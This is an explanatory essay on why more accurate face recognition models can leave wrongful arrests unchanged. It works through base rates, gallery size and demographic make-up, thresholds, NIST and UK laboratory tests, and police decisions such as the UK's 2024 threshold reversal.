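# Why fixing a component's errors can leave a system's harms unchanged

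## Components, systems and the harms they produce

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people seldom use a model by itself. A police force, a bank or a social media company connects the model to a database, sets the score above which the software reports a result, and gives the results to staff who act on them. Engineers usually measure the model's accuracy and bias separately from the rest of this system, but the harm people suffer depends on all of it. Improving the model may therefore reduce that harm by less than the improvement would suggest, leave it unchanged, or increase it.

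Police have continued to arrest people on false face recognition matches even as the software has become more accurate. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched a poor surveillance image to his photograph. Between 2020 and 2025 the error rate for searches of a large mugshot database fell by a factor of five in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. More recently, police jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months after a false match tied her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Both arrests and the test results appear in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a review from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science-policy organisation.

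The fivefold drop was in how often the software misses a person who is in the database, but wrong matches put these two people in custody. NIST's testers set the software to produce a wrong match in about one search in 300 and then counted the misses, so the rate of wrong matches stayed the same. The test images were also mugshots, taken face-on in decent light, whereas the search for Williams began with a shadowed frame of store video.

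### The basic terms

A component is one part of a system that someone can test alone, usually the model. The system is the model together with its data, settings, users, rules and the people its use affects. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common accuracy score for models), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) also count procurement, staff incentives and the way an organisation formulates its problem as parts of the system. An outcome is what finally happens to a person, such as an arrest, a refused loan or a deleted post.

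Many models produce a score, and the system reports a match or raises a flag when that score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but more misses. With a better model, the operator can therefore choose to reduce false flags, misses, or both. If the operator uses the whole improvement to catch more true cases, the system will raise as many false flags as before.

The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing looked for is present. The false positive rate is the share of cases without it that the system flags anyway. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are correct. When the thing looked for is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose an insurer screens 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, with software that catches 90 percent of frauds and has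 a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 90 frauds and 99 honest claims, so slightly under half the flags are correct. On a line of business with ten frauds in 10,000 claims, the same software flags nine frauds and about 100 honest claims, so only 8 percent of the flags are correct.

### Counting wrongful actions

A simple piece of accounting connects a model's error rate to what happens to people:

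*expected wrongful actions = number of uses × share of cases without the target × false positive rate × chance that someone acts on the flag × chance that the error is not caught in time*

The model's developer controls only the third term, which also depends on the threshold and on the quality of the images or records that users supply. Managers, laws and courts affect the others. In November 2026, for instance, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Such a rule lowers the fourth term if officers follow it.

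An invented police region runs 100,000 face searches a year. In 60 percent of them, the person sought is not in the database. A false positive rate of 0.4 percent in those searches produces 240 false matches. Officers decide to make an arrest on one false match in twenty, and half of those errors come to light before the arrest, which leaves six wrongful arrests a year. The table uses these figures as its baseline and then introduces a new model with half the false positive rate.

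| Situation | Searches a year | False positive rate | Chance that officers act | Wrongful arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100,000 | 0.4% | 5% | 6 |
| New model, same use | 100,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 3 |
| New model, use up by half | 150,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 4.5 |
| New model, use doubled | 200,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 6 |
| New model, use tripled | 300,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 9 |
| New model, same use, more trust | 100,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 6 |

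The simplest reason harm can persist after a system improves is that its use grows. If the false positive rate halves while use doubles, the number of false positives stays the same. The improvement may itself cause the growth. The Federation of American Scientists observes that agencies may deploy accurate systems more widely, so a more accurate system can make more errors in total. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the use of computing power. Economists call this pattern the rebound effect or Jevons paradox. When efficiency lowers the price of something, people use more of it.

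Errors in NIST's tests have halved about every two years over several decades, according to the Federation. If the rate of false matches in real investigations fell at that pace, use would have to grow by about 41 percent a year to keep the number of false matches constant. The Federation puts the world market for face recognition at almost nine billion dollars in 2025 and projects over 30 billion by 2034, which is growth of roughly 14 percent a year. Revenue is a poor measure of how many searches are run, since prices change and one licence may cover any number of searches. Still, on these figures, growth in use alone looks too slow to hold harm constant, unless errors in the field fall much more slowly than errors in the tests or another factor also changes.

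Other terms probably do change. An agency that can search easily may extend searches from serious crimes to minor ones, and to suspects who are less likely to be in the database. If the share of searches for people who are not in the database rose from 60 to 90 percent in the invented region, 200,000 searches with the new model would lead to nine wrongful arrests instead of six. The last row of the table shows that, even with no growth in use, the gain disappears if officers who hear that the software has improved become twice as willing to act on it.

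So the terms depend on one another, and anyone who fills in the formula with convenient guesses will get a reassuring but worthless answer. Kroll and colleagues describe this as a recurrent mistake in industrial safety, where organisations multiply several small failure probabilities, some of them taken on trust from a manufacturer, and gain a false sense of control. The formula is better for keeping track of what has and hasn't been measured than for prediction.

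Counting a component's errors also misses some harms. Dobbe gives the example of a face recognition system used by someone who means to marginalise a group, where greater accuracy makes the harm worse. A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical predictive policing tool whose designers equalise false positives in patrol dispatches across regions. The tool satisfies its fairness criterion, but minority residents may still see as many excess patrols as before.

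### Three claims about harm

The claim that a better model "did not help" can mean that harm stayed the same, fell less than the error rate did, or rose, and each of these findings needs its own evidence.

It is hard to establish that harm stayed the same after a change. Doing so requires counts of one outcome before and after, in comparable populations, with enough events for a real difference to show. The public record contains far too few wrongful arrests after a face match for such a comparison. The Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine in the United States as of March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June, puts the number at over a dozen. By the usual statistical standard, a count of nine is compatible with an underlying average of about four to 17, so harm could halve or double between two such periods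 without anyone being able to tell. The counts also include only cases that came to light, and the increase from nine to over a dozen could reflect new arrests, old ones newly discovered, or a looser rule for what counts.

To show that harm fell by less than the error rate, an evaluator needs the outcome count and the false positive rate in actual use, both before and after the fix. A benchmark figure cannot replace the rate in actual use, for the reasons that NIST's mugshot test illustrates. The evaluator must also say whether harm is measured per use or in total, because the two measures can support different conclusions. In the fourth row of the table, wrongful arrests per search have halved, but the number of wrongful arrests in the region has not changed.

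Whether the new model increased harm depends on what would have happened without it. With 300,000 searches, it leads to nine wrongful arrests, up from six before, but the old model would have led to 18 at that volume. The new model prevented nine wrongful arrests if searches tripled because crime tripled, but added three if they tripled because the new model made searching attractive. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the counts alone. They would need something like a staggered introduction, in which some police forces switch models earlier than others and the late ones show what would have happened without the switch.

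Before-and-after data of this quality are rare. One of the Federation's proposals would require agencies to publish how many searches they run, how often matches lead to arrests and how often identifications turn out to be wrong, which suggests that agencies don't routinely publish these figures. Private firms may not even collect them. The Federal Trade Commission found that Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, had no procedure for tracking false alerts or what employees did about them. If the company had bought a better model, it would have had no earlier record to compare the results with.

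### From spacecraft to fairness

Engineers knew long before machine learning that reliable components can form an unsafe system. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) distinguishes two properties that people often conflate: reliability, the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time, and safety, the absence of accidents. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the difference. The spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The onboard software treated a signal from the legs as proof of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though neither the legs nor the software had malfunctioned. Leveson concludes that safety is "a system property, not a component property".

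A false match can belong in this class of accident, although it looks like a simple component failure. If an operator sets a face search to return a wrong name once in 300 searches, and it does, the software is working as specified. The accident happens when one of those expected errors reaches a detective who treats the result as an identification.

*Engineering a Safer World* also describes cases where reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. A system can also be less reliable but safer, as when it is designed to fail into a harmless state. Dobbe gives the example of weather prediction in aviation. Forecasts are often wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

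Work on components is still worthwhile. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, accepts that many losses still come from component failures, but argues that interactions among parts that all work as designed are growing in number and importance. The paper treats safety as a control problem, in which engineers must keep the behaviour of the whole system within set limits, and it bases a method of hazard analysis on that idea. Kroll and colleagues apply the argument to AI. They hold that good results on benchmarks for bias, robustness or alignment are necessary, but that these results describe only a component and cannot by themselves establish safety. The evidence for these arguments comes mostly from accident investigations. Because investigators study systems that went wrong, their cases prove that reliable parts can produce a disaster but cannot be used to estimate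 how often better parts fail to help.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) reached a similar position on algorithmic fairness in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They define the "framing trap" as the failure to model the entire system in which a social goal such as fairness is supposed to hold. They distinguish three frames. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks how well the model's outputs fit the labels in its data. In the data frame, the researcher also questions the inputs and labels, for example whether they reflect past discrimination. Most fairness research had reached this frame. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that make the decision.

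Their example is the risk score that some US courts give judges who must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer may guarantee that the racial disparity stays below some limit if the court uses the recommended thresholds. But the guarantee holds only for judges who follow the recommendations, and judges do so inconsistently. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool recommends detention for 20 percent of defendants in each of two groups. Judges detain all of these, plus 5 percent of the remaining defendants in one group and 15 percent in the other. The tool's recommendations have no disparity, but the court detains 24 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second.

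Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that trading one model property for another need not produce the same trade-off in the decisions people make with the model. For example, giving up some of a model's accuracy so that staff can interpret it need not make their decisions less accurate, and can make them more accurate, because the effect depends on how people use the output.

The framing trap is an argument about method, while *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) provides a proof. The paper mostly uses a standard called individual fairness, which requires that two people who are similar for a given task have similar chances of a good result. If *D* is the agreed distance between two people for that task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* and *q* are their chances, then the difference between *p* and *q* can be at most *D*. For example, people who are equally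 qualified for a job are at distance zero, so they must have the same chance of seeing an advertisement for it.

Suppose two advertisers compete for one space on a web page. An employer bids to show a job advertisement to two equally qualified women with probability 0.8 for each, which is fair. A seller of household goods bids with probability 0.6 for the first woman, who has just had a baby and is buying a great deal, and 0.1 for the second, who is not. This is also fair, because the difference is relevant to selling household goods. Whenever both bid, the seller outbids the employer. The first woman therefore sees the job advertisement only if the seller stays out and the employer bids, which has a probability of (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32. For the second woman, the probability is (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task, but the first woman is less than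 half as likely as the second to see the job advertisement.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that this is general. For any two tasks on which people differ in some way, there are classifiers that are fair alone but unfair in competition, whatever rule decides between them. The theorem does not establish how common such combinations are. As evidence that the effect occurs in practice, Dwork and Ilvento cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because demand for the attention of certain groups was high.

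The platform can remedy this at the level of the system by first drawing at random which advertiser gets a chance at the space, and only then running that advertiser's classifier. With even odds, each woman sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4. However, the space stays empty more often and both advertisers reach fewer people in total, which gives a platform an obvious reason not to do it.

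A combined system can also look unfair even when it hasn't widened the differences between individuals' chances. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of success with each application, while in another group half the people have a chance of 1 and half have a chance of 0.5. Both groups average 0.75. After two applications, the share with at least one success is 0.9375 in the first group and 0.875 in the second. A gap between the groups has opened even though individuals' chances have moved closer together, and Dwork and Ilvento regard this gap as a technicality. They therefore advise that testing components separately is not enough to establish whether a system is fair or unfair.

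Later work has moved towards systems as companies build them. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan study processes in which people may drop out at any of several stages. In *From Models to Systems* (2024), Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, some of them at LinkedIn, study recommenders that add up the scores of several models. One model may predict whether a user will click on a job posting and another whether the user will apply, and the platform combines the two with the same weights for everybody. If one group of users cares more about attractive postings and another about postings that fit their background, weights tuned on all users tend to suit the majority, and the others get worse recommendations even when both models are fair. Hsu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between groups. Better models shrink only one part of that limit, and the rest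 comes from weights that do not match what each group wants.

Repairs to a single component can go wrong in the same way. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer who notices that its job advertisement reaches too few women and responds by bidding more for women in general. The higher bids win space where competition is weak, for women without small children, but they still lose to the household-goods seller, who values new mothers most. The employer's figures now show men and women seeing the advertisement equally often. Mothers still do not see it, and the law may bar the employer from collecting the information that would reveal this.

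## How the size and make-up of a face database produce false matches

A face recognition model compares two photographs and scores how alike the faces are, and a developer can test how well it does this. A police search may repeat that comparison across millions of photographs, so the number of wrong people it returns also depends on how many faces the database holds and whose they are.

### From probe image to candidate list

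A search starts with a probe image, the photograph of an unknown person. The software converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face, as it already has for every photograph in the gallery, the database of known faces. In the usual design, described in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the software compares the probe with every gallery image, gives each pair a similarity score and sorts the results. Each developer uses its own scale. NIST warns that the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the two photographs show the same person.

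The operator can set a threshold so that the candidate list contains only people whose scores reach it, in which case the list is often empty. Or the software can return a fixed number of candidates, say the 20 with the highest scores, however low those scores are. According to NIST, police have traditionally used fixed-length lists and had an investigator rule people out.

If a search always returns a fixed list of 20 candidates and the person sought is not in the database, all 20 are the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return any candidate. With fixed lists it is always 100 percent, and a more accurate model can't lower it. In the invented police region, fixed lists would produce 20 false candidates in each of the 60,000 yearly searches for people who aren't in the database.

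The usual accuracy figure for this kind of search counts only searches for people who are in the gallery. It measures how often the right person ranks at or near the top of the candidate list, which NIST considers an appropriate way to compare algorithms for investigations in which people review the candidates. An algorithm could score 100 percent and still return an entirely wrong list in most of a police force's searches, if most of the people the force searches for aren't in the gallery.

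### How false matches grow with the gallery

A threshold allows a search to return nobody, but every extra face in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to exceed it. Let *p* be the false match rate, the chance that the software reports a match when it compares two different people. One comparison with a stranger correctly gives no match with probability 1 − *p*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them give no match with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

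*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Here *P* is the false positive identification rate. When *P* is small, it is close to *N* × *p*, so doubling the gallery size *N* roughly doubles *P*.

If a gallery holds 19 million images and the false match rate is one in a million, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery produces 19 false matches on average, and the chance of it producing none is about six in a billion. A model with a tenth of that false match rate produces 1.9 on average, and about 85 percent of these searches still return at least one. To reduce that share to 1 percent, the developer would need a false match rate of about one in 1.9 billion.

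The formula also explains why a benchmark result may not hold for a bigger database. NIST's mugshot test produced one false match in about 300 searches of a gallery of 1.6 million images, which corresponds to a false match rate of roughly one in 530 million comparisons. If an operator used the same model and threshold to search 19 million images, about one search in 28 would return a false match.

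The comparisons in a real search are not fully independent, because they all share one probe image and some faces resemble more strangers than others do. Suppose one probe in ten has a false match rate of one in a million and the rest never match a stranger. The average rate is still one in ten million, but only 10 percent of searches return a false match, and each of those returns about 19 wrong candidates. The formula's 85 percent is therefore likely to be too high for a real system, though the average number of wrong candidates per search is the same.

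Some algorithms avoid the effect, so a better component can solve a problem that comes from the size of the system. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that most search algorithms make *N* separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not. Some of that minority stabilise the highest scores that strangers receive, which keeps the false positive identification rate flat as the gallery grows. The formula is wrong for these algorithms, and an agency can learn their rate only by running searches.

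### Who is in the gallery

Face recognition software is more likely to confuse two people of the same sex, age and ethnic background than two people who differ in these respects. A person whose group fills much of the gallery is therefore up against more potential lookalikes. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, study this "watchlist imbalance effect". For a gallery with two groups, they estimate the false positive identification rate as

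*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)^N₁ × (1 − p₂)^N₂*

where *N₁* is the number of gallery faces from the same group as the person in the probe image, *N₂* is the number from the other group, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the false match rates within the person's group and across groups.

Suppose a gallery holds 100,000 faces, 90 percent of them from one group. The model's false match rate is one in a million for two people from the same group, whichever group that is, and one in ten million for two people from different groups. A search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a false match about 8.7 percent of the time if that person belongs to the larger group, and about 1.9 percent of the time if they belong to the smaller one. If the gallery were split evenly, the rate would be about 5.4 percent for both groups.

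A group that is a minority in the gallery can still get false matches more often if the model has a higher false match rate for that group. NIST gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the false match rate is one in 100,000 among women, one in ten million among men, and zero between women and men. About 18 percent of searches for women who are not in the gallery return a false match, compared with 0.8 percent for men.

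Drozdowski and colleagues tested their formula on about 13,000 people from MORPH, an academic collection of face photographs, using an open-source model called ArcFace. They kept only images close to passport standard. In single comparisons, the model falsely matched two women almost four times as often as two men. It falsely matched a woman with a man far less often than two women or two men. They then built some galleries with equal numbers of women and men, and others in which one sex made up 75 or 90 percent.

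In the balanced gallery, women had the higher false positive identification rate, as the single comparisons would suggest. Galleries with more women widened the gap. In the gallery that was 75 percent male, the rates for men and women were nearly identical, and at 90 percent male the men's rate was higher. This fits a simple formula in which, if women's false match rate is four times men's and matches between the sexes are rare enough to ignore, the two sexes have equal false positive identification rates when men make up 80 percent of the gallery. The formula overestimated the rates but closely predicted the ratio between the sexes. The experiment covers one model, one dataset and good photographs, so it confirms the mechanism but does not show how large the effect is in police work.

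Drozdowski and colleagues suggest, as a remedy for future study, balancing the gallery with synthetic faces. In the example of 100,000 faces, adding 80,000 synthetic faces from the smaller group would equalise the two groups' rates at about 9.4 percent, mainly by raising the smaller group's rate. The fairness measure would improve, but if the operator discarded matches to synthetic faces, as a sensible operator would, the real people in the gallery would be exactly as likely to come up as before.

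Imbalance in the training data can mask the effect of imbalance in the gallery. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) trained models on celebrity photographs with different proportions of men and women, and measured how often the closest gallery image showed the right person. More men in the training data made the models better at recognising men and worse at recognising women. Imbalance in the gallery often has the opposite effect. An audit can therefore understate a model's bias when the training data and the gallery are imbalanced in the same way, as they will be if a developer randomly splits one collection into training and test images.

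The make-up of the gallery was also at issue in a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that the service had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people, and that a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent rather than the 99 percent that the documentation recommended for law enforcement. Amazon also argued that the ACLU's gallery might have contained disproportionately many people of colour, which would produce the same pattern. The ACLU replied that a product with an inaccurate default setting and little guidance was itself dangerous.

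Amazon's second objection is a sound defence of the model. Without the false match rates for each group, nobody can tell from the 28 matches how much the model and the gallery each contributed. The objection is a weaker defence of the product, because a police force that searches a mugshot gallery with the same imbalance will get the same uneven results.

Whether an uneven gallery harms the people in the larger group depends on how the system is used. In live surveillance, as in Rite Aid's stores, staff confront the person in front of the camera, and the false positive identification rate measures that person's risk. In a police search after a crime, a false match harms someone in the gallery rather than the unknown person in the probe image.

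If the search returns every candidate above the threshold, the risk that a person in the gallery comes up as a false match doesn't depend on the gallery's size. It depends on how many searches the police run for people of each group. Suppose they run 1,000 searches in the 100,000-face example, 500 for each group, all for people who aren't in the gallery. Everyone in the gallery then has the same risk, about 0.055 percent. If 900 of the searches are for the larger group, the risk is 0.091 percent for its members and 0.019 percent for the others.

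### The 2025 test of the UK police algorithm

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports its test of the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database. The probe images showed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and included selfies, snapshots and custody-style portraits. The gallery held about 180,000 police custody images, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own reference image in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

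With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table gives the results with a threshold, in percent. The second column covers searches for people in the gallery, and the others show how often a search for someone who wasn't in it returned a false match.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False match, all | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
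| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 2.4 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match 9.9 percent of the time, against 0.4 percent for Black men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent, but the difference between the groups is still far too large to be due to chance. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches but created a gap in correct matches between racial groups. The software then found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

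Because the gallery was balanced, these gaps come from the algorithm, not the watchlist imbalance effect. The volunteers were also balanced, but the people police search for are not. The laboratory therefore recalculated who would appear as the top false candidate if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The next table shows the result at a threshold of 0.70 and each group's share of the arrests.

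| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates, equal searches | Share of false top candidates, searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

When the algorithm and gallery stay the same but the people searched for change, Black women's share of the false top candidates falls from 37 to 9 percent, and white men's rises from 4 to 29 percent. The share of searches that return any candidate falls from 34 to 13 percent. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that who is searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

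That conclusion is correct about the totals, but the bias remains. Black women make up 1 percent of the arrests and 9 percent of the false candidates, while white men make up 69 percent of the arrests and 29 percent of the false candidates. The recalculation also used arrests, which are only a stand-in for searches, and kept the gallery balanced. A gallery with the same make-up as the arrests would contain far more white men, so they would receive more of the false matches.

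The size of the gallery is a more serious limitation. If the algorithm behaves as the simple formula assumes, the 2.7 percent false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 would rise to about 94 percent in a gallery of 19 million. Applying the formula to each ethnic group separately and averaging the results gives a lower figure, about 67 percent, because false matches for white people would remain uncommon. The wide gap between these estimates is a good reason not to treat either as a forecast. At a threshold of 0.90, there were no false matches in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08 percent, which by the same formula would rise to about 8 percent at 19 million images.

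The photographs were also much better than many that police work with. Faces were in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory notes that scores can shift with image quality and that operators may have to adjust the threshold accordingly. It tested the algorithm without the officers who review the candidates.

### Falling error and persistent gaps in NIST's tests

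NIST's tests cover hundreds of algorithms and show a clear overall trend towards greater accuracy. In August, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that it had come first in NIST's largest mugshot test, which has a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported cutting its errors by more than 40 percent since 2025 in a test that matches visa and border photographs. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that other vendors are close behind. But *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between demographic groups persisted in the September results for one-to-one comparisons.

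These differences are mostly in false matches, as misses vary much less between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the testers set one threshold for each algorithm, then compare high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best algorithm of March 2025 had a false match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. At those rates, a search for a woman from the second group would more likely than not produce a false match if the gallery held 35 other women from that group. For the men, it would take about 10,000. An operator of a large search system would choose a much stricter threshold, which would lower both rates but would not necessarily close the gap between them.

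A ratio between two extreme groups exaggerates the typical difference, and small groups give noisy estimates. Across the ten best algorithms, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Mislabelled photographs may explain some of these differences, since two pictures of one person under different names look like a false match. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. The company has an interest in that estimate and no data were published to support it, but NIST's images can't show what happens in practice either.

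NIST also measures demographic gaps in full searches, using a gallery of about 350,000 people that is deliberately uneven, as real galleries are. One algorithm returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which explains only a small part of the gap, so the algorithm must account for the remaining factor of roughly 60. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women, so a buyer's choice between the two matters a great deal. The Federation's review of successive versions from leading vendors found that some had greatly reduced their demographic gaps since 2018, while others had not, and some gaps had grown, which makes overall accuracy a poor guide to which algorithm to buy.

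NIST tests face recognition algorithms, but not police searches with surveillance footage, the thresholds that customers set or the decisions of the people who review candidates. Vendors choose whether to take part. Even a modest drop in image quality has a large effect. The best mugshot algorithm of March 2026 missed one person in 500 with mugshots, but about one in 30 when matching kiosk photographs to a gallery of visa portraits.

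Critics have called NIST's images unrealistically good. NIST accepts that its images don't cover every kind of defect, but points out that the gaps in false matches appear even in excellent photographs. Poor images could widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm.

NIST also cautions that its false positive rates for full searches apply only to its own gallery. It advises operators to run large batches of searches on the system they use, and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. Raising the threshold, however, makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery. In the UK test, a police force that wanted a false positive rate of no more than 1 percent for Black women would have needed a threshold above 0.85. At 0.85, the software already missed almost 5 percent of the Black men who were in the gallery.

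## How police set thresholds and act on a face match

In 2024, British police raised the threshold on their national face search, which removed three-quarters of the results, then reversed the change a month later. The software stayed the same throughout. In the United States, the known wrongful arrests following face matches resulted mostly from what officers did after the software returned a name.

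### The UK's reversed threshold change

Officers across the UK can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. In March 2024 the National Physical Laboratory gave the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, draft findings of a possible bias in the search software, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Police*). In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to reconstruct what happened next.

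In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful. The council reversed the change the following month.

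Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test. At that volume, the higher threshold would have cut the number returning a possible match from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. The documents give figures for possible matches rather than correct ones, so they don't show how many of the lost 10,500 would have helped to solve a crime.

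The laboratory's test suggests that very few of the lost candidates would have been the right person. Suppose the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90, which in the test made the software miss about seven more people in every hundred who were in the gallery. If the 14 percent of searches that still returned a result were all correct, then about 15 searches in 100 were for people in the database, and the higher threshold lost the right person in only one of them. The other 41 searches that stopped returning anything would have returned only wrong names. However, the test used good photographs. The right person gets a lower score in blurred camera footage, so a high threshold loses more correct matches there, and the forces may have been right. The council could have found out by following up a sample of the lost candidates.

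A chief constable sets one threshold for all forces on the council's behalf, as Jones explained in a second answer in March 2026. The aim is to balance fairness against the need to find true matches, and the Home Office issues no guidance on how to strike this balance. The forces noticed at once that they were losing leads, and they complained. People who wrongly appear on a candidate list seldom find out, so they made no comparable complaint. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

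The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the rate of correct matches at the police's setting is over 99 percent. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police use a setting at which false matches for Black women were common.

In reply to the investigation, the Home Office said it took the findings seriously and had already bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It added that trained officers review the results before anyone takes further action. The police have also reissued their training and guidance.

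The new algorithm comes from the vendor IDEMIA and will be part of a new national matching service, according to the Home Office. Forces don't yet have it for routine use. In December 2025 the Home Office expected operational tests early in 2026, and in March Jones expected them in the coming months. In November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces would be able to roll it out from 2027, which is more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

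That announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias". Jones was more careful in March, saying tests had shown that it "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". Whoever sets the threshold will therefore still decide how much bias there is in practice. The old algorithm had a setting with much less bias too, and police abandoned that setting after a month. The government also plans a law requiring independent bias tests and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A test alone would not have prevented the 2024 reversal, because police chiefs already had the laboratory's findings when they made it.

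Police are also searching the database more, partly because of policy. The police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to search the available images before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. UK police ran more than 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024. They ran 291,341 in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent of those returned a possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), in which CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarizes a later inspection. The 74 percent may cover a different set of searches from the earlier 56 percent, so it doesn't prove that the police have lowered the threshold further.

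The Home Office's main assurance is that people check the results. A trained user and an investigating officer must both compare the faces, treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence, and pursue other lines of enquiry before acting. Jones told Parliament that these safeguards "have always been in place". The inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and that forces did not always record their use of the software.

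By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. A committee letter published by the UK Parliament has since relayed allegations that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face matches, in one case after the laboratory's report came out. If forces keep poor records, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that there were no wrongful arrests.

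### From a grainy image to a jail cell

Robert Dillon is a crab fisherman in his fifties who lives in Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024, police arrested him and accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors have dropped the charges. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes the investigation, but it gives one side's account of a lawsuit because the ACLU represents Dillon.

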